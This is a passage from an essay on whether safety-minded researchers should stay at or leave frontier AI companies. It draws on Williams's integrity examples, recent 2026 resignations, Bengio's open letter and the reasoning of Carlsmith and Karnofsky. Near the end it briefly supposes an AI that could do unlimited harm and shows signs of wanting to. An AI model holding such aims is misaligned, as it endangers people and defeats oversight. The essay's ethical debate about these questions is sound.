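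One objection is that George protects his own moral purity while other people die. In a later essay, Williams replied that this charge fits a man who refuses because he wants to think of himself as pure, but not one who refuses because of what the weapons do to people. But this reply defends only George's motive. If the other man's research would kill twice as many people as George's would, the extra victims could still ask why George's convictions should count for more than their lives.

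Williams did not claim that integrity outweighs everything. In a companion example, a traveller named Jim can save 19 captives from execution by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams thought he probably should.

### Does leaving help?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In a statement copied in full in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". Three days later, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), another former Anthropic employee described a choice much like George's, in which safety researchers can either stop and be replaced by less conscientious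 people or carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm.

The prospect of a good replacement is a reason to leave a job, although George's colleague used the threat of a replacement as a reason to take one. Suppose a researcher's work at a company has a ten-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and her replacement's would have a seven-in-a-million chance. By staying, she adds only three in a million, or 24,000 lives in expectation. If she would add five in a million at an independent organisation, or 40,000 lives, she should leave, even though she does her best work at the company. If her replacement would be careless and have only a two-in-a-million chance, she should stay, because she would then add eight in a million, or 64,000 lives.

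Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, thinks many people working on safety at frontier AI companies should leave. In an open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and says Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore has an interest in people leaving, but he can also offer them an alternative.

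Benton chose METR, an organisation that independently assesses the risks from AI systems. He doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening there, and he hopes to show that outside checks are possible. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic, argues for working inside a leading company because it can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out policies that regulators could later require and gather data about what advanced AI can do. All these reasons concern consequences, so evidence could in principle show whether each man is right about his own job.

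Coxon's labour was probably easy to replace, but the attention he drew was not. By 10 September his post had over 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that he hadn't told people what to do about the danger. That complaint is only partly fair, since he had called for agreements between companies to control the pace of AI development and said a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. His post also prompted people who hadn't resigned to speak out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Samuel Marks, who led a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior employees of AI companies are, the more concerned they are. The next person to resign may get much less attention, so Coxon's case is weak evidence of what a hundredth resignation would achieve.

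### Taking part

Some of Coxon's objections would hold even if leaving changed nothing. He wrote that nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat. This objection is about who is entitled to risk everyone's life, and it would apply even if the gamble were likely to succeed.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He joined anyway, to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. His principle is a reason for him to support laws that would restrain every company, including his own. Taking the job would violate it only if working there makes him a party to the wrong.

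That depends partly on the work. Coxon helped make the models more capable, so he was in much the same position as George. A safety researcher is more like someone at George's laboratory who keeps the germs from escaping, which protects people but also helps the laboratory stay open. If the researcher's test results mainly reassure regulators about a system she thinks is deadly, she has a strong duty-based reason to resign, whoever takes her place.

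Bengio makes a more sweeping claim, that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". Taken literally, it can't guide a researcher deciding whether to resign, because leaving may also increase the risk. It is more useful as a rule for companies, which could decline to build a dangerous system.

### What the job does to a person

Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, announced in February 2026 that he was leaving. In a letter quoted by CNN (2026), he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". This reason for leaving is about character, and it resembles Williams's concern about integrity. In his own letter, Bengio describes the same difficulty in himself. For years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he told himself that others would fix any catastrophic risks in time.

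Money can encourage such beliefs. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have received any shares in Anthropic, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. He also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that competition would force it to cut corners. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now. He acknowledged that they could bias his decisions, but weighed this against the money he could donate and the freedom and security the shares would give him and his family. One reader reported an argument that working among friends who believe in the company compromises a person's judgement more than the shares do. If so, refusing the shares would not be enough to protect it.

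Coxon said that many colleagues shared his fears but stayed in their jobs because of a kind of fatalism. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a *Time* interview reprinted by The Bhutanese, he describes people who have accepted that the race is happening and decided to concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. Their attitude is very close to the popular version of Epictetus. Helvidius also stayed at his post, but he kept speaking up. Hubinger and Marks came closer to Helvidius's example when they publicly confirmed Coxon's warning while working for the company Coxon had just left.

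A person who stays can also protect her judgement by deciding in advance what would make her leave. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, has said he wouldn't want to be part of building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause was likely to persuade governments and other companies to act, which he called an inherently difficult political judgement. Most cases may well be unclear, and in those the employee would be relying on the same kind of judgement that Bengio says failed him for years.
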